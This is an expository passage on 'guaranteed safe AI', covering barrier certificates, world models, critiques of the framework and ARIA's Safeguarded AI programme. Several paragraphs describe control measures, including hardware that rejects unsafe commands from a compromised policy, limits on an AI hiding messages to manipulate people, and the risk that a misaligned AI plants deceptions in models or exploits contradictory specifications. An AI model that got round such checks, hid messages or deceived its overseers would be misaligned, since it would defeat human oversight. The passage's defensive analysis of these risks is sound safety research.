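Some AI researchers want proofs like these for systems far more general than a truck or a drone. *Guaranteed safe AI* is their name for a family of methods in which an AI system comes with a mathematical argument that the harm it can do is limited. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the framework in 2024.

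Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. They compare today's AI with early bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better.

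### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. That evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

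The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, the model should *overapproximate* them, which means including everything that can happen, even if it also includes some things that can't.

The specification determines what is relevant enough to model. If it only forbids a truck from hitting the vehicle in front, the model can leave out a cyclist beside the truck, but if it forbids harming anyone, the model must include the cyclist, the cargo and perhaps the hospital whose delivery is late. A narrow specification therefore makes the modelling easier, but the guarantee covers fewer harms.

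A barrier certificate fits this scheme closely. The differential equation is the world model, h is the specification, and the certificate is the proof. The verifier is whatever checks that the barrier inequality holds at every state. A safety filter does some of that checking while the machine runs, which the scheme also allows.

The function h often both expresses the safety requirement and helps prove that the system meets it. For the car approaching an obstacle at distance D, the requirement is that D stay above zero. The function D − v²/(2a) is part of the proof, because it excludes states from which the car can no longer stop. An auditor should look at the condition on D to see what is being guaranteed, and at the condition on D − v²/(2a) to see whether the system can meet that guarantee.

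Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
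| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for a few properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using internal states too |
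| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

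Barrier certificates rate highest on this scale for their proofs. Prajna's degree-four polynomial is arguably at Level 10, and a verified neural barrier is at Level 9. Their specifications are at Level 3, because each covers a single property, such as a distance or an angle.

The world models are harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at Level 4 or 5 in principle, but the hand-built model of Alan and colleagues' truck left out brake lag and was wrong by up to 4 m/s². Level 3 would be a generous rating for it. The image generator behind the taxiing-aircraft proof is a trained black box, so it belongs at Level 1, even though the verification built on it was rigorous. A system can have a verifier near the top of the scale and a world model near the bottom, in which case the guarantee about the physical machine is only as good as the world model.

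### What a self-driving car would have to model

One of the worked examples in the framework is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, so that avoiding a pedestrian can outrank staying in lane. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, and each needs formal models of:

- the car's other components
- the agents and objects around it, and how they behave
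- the surroundings, such as the road layout, the time of day and the weather
- people, with their preferences and objectives

Of the items on this list, the truck's certificate covers one other vehicle and a limit on how hard it can brake. Covering the rest would take more variables or more error bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues expect experts to write some of these models and machine learning to supply others.

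The car also has runtime monitors, which check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. The backup has a smaller specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions. This is the right design for the wet-road problem, but it has a drawback. If the main controller assumes braking at 8 m/s² and the backup assumes only 4, the car has to keep enough distance for the backup to work on a wet road, and so gives up much of the benefit of the stronger assumption.

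Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitor to act "predictively", before the assumption fails. A monitor that compares motion with the model can't do this for an assumption about tyre grip, but a rain sensor could if the designers had anticipated rain.

Waymo's trouble on California's freeways shows how much the scenarios have to include. If the model omits construction closures, a proof that the car keeps its distance from every other vehicle could be valid even when the car is driving in a closed lane.

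### Can anyone build an adequate model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody can formally prove AI systems safe, at least against the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original framework for guaranteed safe AI, quotes the article at length and answers it point by point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

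Dickson starts from the familiar point that proofs apply to models of physical systems rather than to the systems themselves. For example, engineers on NASA's Perseverance lander proved that its onboard software was free of certain bugs, but proved nothing about the physical process of landing on Mars. Dickson also objects that even with a perfect model of the dynamics, a prover needs detailed data about the initial conditions, which nobody can collect for something like a virus in a human body.

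Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving its precise value or requiring precise initial data. A robust barrier function works the same way, allowing for a range of disturbances instead of a known one. The reply is correct, and the pendulum shows that such models can be useful, but someone still has to know that 50 degrees is a true upper limit.

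Dalrymple and colleagues had already anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers.

The model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation. This works for uncertainty that someone can quantify, but not for an effect nobody thought of, because ε covers only the errors people expected.

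Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof needs a model that holds for every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in billions of network weights that nobody can audit, which would make it useless as a trusted world model.

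Their last answer is that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. I find no good reply to this among the critics. When Alan and colleagues specified δ = 4.5 m/s², anyone with a truck could test it. Nobody can test the unstated assumptions behind a set of evaluations in the same way. Still, some strategies need fewer assumptions than others. If a robot arm is inside a steel cage, people outside are safe as long as the cage holds, and nobody needs to model the arm's software.

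The most contested example is predicting whether a virus is dangerous. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that a proof could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect a human. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because an overapproximation usually rules out some acceptable cases.

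Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the other critic whom Ammann answers, thinks even this is far out of reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that biologists can't explain about 40% of the RNA in humans, and that such predictions would need quantum chemistry. The narrower specification also doesn't cover a virus that destroys wheat.

Steve Omohundro, another signatory, gave a different answer in the comments under Ammann's article. He wrote that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and a proof would show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else; nobody was proposing that software decide which sequences are safe. This proposal is much more realistic because the world model covers only the machine. It is also more modest than the example in the 2024 framework, where an AI system verifies for a given sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays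 below a set limit. The board would still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

Ammann accepts that the method is limited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds replies that advocates describe a method for closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility, but call it necessary for advanced AI when arguing for its importance. This is a fair criticism of how people have argued for the framework, but not a reason to avoid using it on a power grid.

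Hatfield-Dodds also says that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This criticism is mistaken, because the guarantee given by Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex theorem depends on the monitors running.

Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that neural certificates either assume an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or don't scale. Those assumptions fail in open environments, so Delgrange proposes that the machine keep measuring how far its model can be trusted. For example, a warehouse robot might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, even though the robot has never seen the forklifts that use the route. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified until there was enough data. The proposal resembles the barrier around the data in Luo and Ma's CRABS, but it is so far a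 research agenda without experiments.

### What if people can do anything?

The hardest step for the framework is going from modelling a pendulum to modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that an interpretable model could predict human behaviour accurately. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead, where the model lists a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every one of them. If the set includes everything a person can do, the model can't be wrong about people, but there may be no action that is safe for every behaviour in the set.

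Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1 m from the path of a car and could run into it at 3 m/s, which takes a third of a second. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and reacts instantly. Once it is closer than its stopping distance, v²/(2a), it can avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out only by getting past first. Covering that distance takes v/(2a) seconds, so the car is safe if

v/(2a) ≤ 1/3 second,

which gives a top speed of 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. At 50 km/h, a badly timed step would lead to an impact at about 39 km/h. A car that slowed to 19 km/h for everyone on the pavement would be annoying but usable. On a wet road, the limit would be about 10 km/h.

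The problem is worse with an oncoming driver who may swerve across the centre line at any moment. Slowing down doesn't help, because the other car can hit a stationary one too. The condition therefore has no solution at any speed, and the certified safe set on a two-way road is empty.

A designer can narrow the set of behaviours the proof must cover, for example by assuming that oncoming drivers stay in their lane. Mobileye's distance rules do this by assuming limits on how hard other drivers brake. The proof then depends on an assumption about people that is sometimes false.

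The other escape is to change the specification from "no collision" to "no collision that the car causes". Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a formula of this kind:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been harmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Evaluating this means running the world model twice with the same unknown factors, once with the AI's actions and once without. If a swerving driver hits a parked car in both runs, the AI is not responsible. However, somebody has to decide what the AI "doing nothing" means in the second run. For a truck at 20 m/s behind a braking vehicle, it could mean that nobody touches the pedals. The truck then crashes in that run, so an AI that also crashes meets the specification. If it means that the truck never left the depot, the AI is responsible for every crash that the truck's presence contributed to.

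Ammann points out that large groups can be easier to model than individuals. Suppose a million homes each have a 2 kW kettle that is on 5% of the time. If people act independently, total demand is almost always within 2 MW of 100 MW, whereas a model in which anyone may do anything has to allow for every value from 0 to 2,000 MW. A grid controller can work with the first range, but planning for the second would be very expensive. However, people stop acting independently when they all react to the same event, and the AI can cause such an event. For example, if it lowers the price of electricity at six o'clock, a large number of people may turn on their kettles then.

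Even a rough overapproximation is hard to imagine for an AI system that talks to people. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by messages of fewer than N bits, with N to be found by experiment. At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits is 125 characters, shorter than most text messages of any substance. To prevent hidden messages, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse. This could work for some mathematical problems, but few questions that people ask have a single correct answer.

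Institutions present both difficulties. An AI that advises a ministry affects the world through what officials decide to do, and the officials also respond to one another. No accepted equation describes this process, and there is no obvious choice for the function h. If the model assumes that the ministry might do anything in its power after reading the advice, no advice can be proved harmless.

### Proofs down to the hardware

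A safety filter works only if commands can't reach the motors without passing through it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose to prevent such bypasses with proofs at every level, from the software to the chip. *Proof-carrying code* comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and *provably compliant hardware* runs only code with such a proof. Their examples include a graphics chip that runs only certified programs and an aircraft that can't be flown into buildings.

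The proposals rely heavily on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, and a simple checker can accept or reject them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark describes the goal as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

In a robot with a barrier filter, the motor drive itself could test whether L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh and reject any command that fails. The test takes a few multiplications, so the chip could be simple, and a policy that took over the main computer would still be unable to make the motors execute an unsafe command. This is an improvement on relying on software permissions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, so the hardware needs its own proof and protection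 against tampering.

The motor drive still relies on sensors for its state and on an engineer for the f and g in its model. If a cargo is heavier than the model assumes, compliant hardware will enforce the wrong inequality. The aircraft designed not to fly into buildings also depends on its sensors and model, just as Auto GCAS depends on its terrain map.

Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These measures can show that nobody has changed the program since it was checked, but they can't show whether the brake pads have worn down since then. Keeping a physical system matched to its proof therefore also requires maintenance and inspection.

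Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful programs in such a system will mostly not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Nobody has demonstrated this conversion for anything like a vision-language-action model. A barrier filter doesn't need this conversion, because its proof doesn't depend on what the policy contains.

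### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. ARIA is spending £59 million on it, according to the agency's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, designed the programme.

Dalrymple's early 2024 thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted process that lets an autonomous system operate only with a proof of safety. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. More powerful AI would then search for a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. In the thesis, barrier certificates are one of several kinds of proof that the gatekeeper could accept.

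The programme had three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce controllers and proofs, and applications. It aimed to show that, in at least one narrow domain such as balancing a power grid, a system with a guarantee could also outperform current practice. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade the world's AI developers to use their strongest systems only with such guarantees. According to a simplified calculation in the thesis, persuading them would require a route to safety that took under 15 years and kept more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

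The thesis also calls for first applications to be problems that scientists understand in principle, where the dynamics aren't too sensitive to initial conditions and the main difficulty is the number of moving parts. So the programme accepted from the start much of what Dickson says about the limits of modelling.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, through which it had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

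Version 2 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026, with Ammann as programme director. In it, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools. Ammann's second reason for the change is that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. This is a large retreat from the original ambition, as Ammann openly acknowledges.

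The new version gives barrier methods a clearer place. It lists barrier functions among the classical certificates and control barrier functions among the neural ones, although engineers have written many control barrier functions by hand. It also describes a controlled physical system as a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. This is close to the Simplex architecture with ModelPlex's monitors added. ARIA's funded projects include work on supermartingale certificates, which are related to stochastic barrier certificates, and on the formal certification of AI agents.

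But the first applications are now in cybersecurity, with physical systems to come later. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The stated reasons are that AI is making cyberattacks easier, that results come faster in information technology, and that there is a precedent in HACMS, an American defence programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The labour of writing proofs held the approach back, but AI can now write them. ARIA currently invites teams to build verified components in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break each one.

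The new order puts the easiest world models first, although none of these reasons is that physical modelling proved too hard. A manufacturer can make a chip that follows its specification almost perfectly, and a firewall handles messages in a format that people defined. A successful firewall would show that AI can write large proofs about useful systems, but it would provide little evidence about whether a proof still holds when there is brake lag, glare or ice.

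Some work on physical systems continues. ARIA reports that one team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and modelled its supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to produce a certified physical system.

### What changes when proofs are cheap?

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what it must do, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They called the last two steps the hard ones and wanted people to keep control of the specification. The best automated system they cited could prove about 83% of the theorems in one existing library. Ammann reported in 2025 that success rates on another benchmark, miniF2F, had risen from 26% to 63% in about a year.

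In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finding proofs now looks much less like the obstacle to proposals for guaranteed safe AI.

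Retraining a policy voids a closed-loop proof based on a barrier certificate, but that matters less if AI can produce a new proof easily. AI may also find certificates for systems with more than the four or five state variables that current neural methods handle, perhaps by splitting a machine into parts and proving a property of each. This is plausible but not certain, because the numerical methods slow down as variables are added, which better reasoning may not fix, and some systems have no certificate.

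Engineers often simplify a model because they couldn't prove anything about a more realistic one, so AI that makes proofs easier could also lead to better models. Alan and colleagues treated the truck's brake lag as an unknown disturbance, and the resulting guarantee was too weak to rule out a collision. If proofs had been easier, they could have included the brakes, the tyres and a range of loads in the equations and probably obtained a tighter bound. Dickson's complaint that AI helps with proofs and not with models is therefore only partly right. Easier proofs reduce the errors that come from simplifying, but not those that come from not knowing how much grip the road has.

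The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually convenient target because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone had a proof. To trust the result, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not all 17 million lines. For a self-driving car, the statement includes the entire world model, and every equation and error bound in that model is an assumption that the proof checker does not verify.

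A mistake there can make a proof easier to find. Suppose one engineer writes that the car can always brake at 8 m/s² or more, and another adds that on wet roads it can never exceed 4. The two assumptions contradict each other whenever the road is wet. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker would accept a proof that the car is safe on wet roads at any speed. Nothing in an AI's search for proofs rules out using the contradiction, and a very capable AI is more likely to find it. Assumptions that are consistent but too optimistic cause a similar problem, since a search over many controllers will favour those that look safe because the model is wrong.

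Ammann recognises this in the new thesis, writing that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions. AI can assist by looking for contradictions, producing surprising cases that the specification permits, and comparing a model with the scientific literature. In the 2025 article, Ammann warns against automating the modelling completely, because the guarantee would then inherit the AI's mistakes, or its deceptions if it were misaligned.

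Better reading can't replace physical tests for some questions about a model, though. To find out whether δ = 4.5 m/s² is large enough for a loaded truck on a cold morning, someone has to drive the truck and take measurements. Supporting a failure rate of one in a thousand per hour takes 3,000 hours of operation without a failure, and a faster proof search doesn't reduce that time. A hundred trucks could log those hours in little more than a day, but the test would cover only that day's roads and weather.
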